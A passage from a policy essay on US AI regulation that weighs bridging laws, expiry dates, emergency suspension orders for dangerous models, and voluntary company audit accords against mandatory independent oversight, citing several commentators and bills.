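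Rules can shield companies from stricter law as well as from rivals. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could forestall stronger regulation, and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. A bridging law can guard against this by leaving existing powers and state laws intact. The Institute for Security and Technology wants companies to be liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour that would let them escape a lawsuit just by showing that they had followed the rules.

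**Temporary measures may become permanent, or take away the pressure for a proper law.** Both have happened. Congress meant its nuclear liability scheme to last ten years but has extended it to 2065, and more than five years of crash reports on automated cars have not led to a federal safety standard. An expiry date is the usual safeguard, but it can leave a gap, as it did when the EU's exemption for scanning messages expired in April 2026 before its replacement was ready. It would be safer for a temporary duty to end when the permanent one becomes enforceable, and for the regulator to have a deadline for proposing the permanent rule and a duty to explain any delay to Congress.

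Emergency orders need a firmer limit because they restrict one company on one official's judgement. Under the July bill's limits, keeping a model suspended for 18 months would take a provisional order and six final ones, each with its own written finding. That is enough work to discourage a Secretary from using emergency orders instead of regulation.

The Cato Institute argues for the September accord because voluntary checks can adapt faster, and the dates support this. The companies signed on 29 September, and the White House's AI task force later gave them until 31 December, about three months after the signing, to hire auditors. By contrast, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. Companies can also change a voluntary standard in a week if a new model makes it obsolete.

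Voluntary audits are a useful bridge to mandatory oversight because they can move quickly, but speed doesn't justify stopping there. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring independent monitors for every company, including those that would not volunteer. If a standard can be changed in a week, a company can also weaken it that quickly, and several have already weakened their promises to pause.

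*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, sensibly suggests making checks voluntary for everyday risks, such as unreliable business software, and compulsory for catastrophic ones. Congress could build on the accord by requiring the auditors that companies have promised to hire to send their findings to a regulator as well as to the board. The companies would keep the auditors and standards they had already chosen, and the regulator would see the findings long before government testing began.
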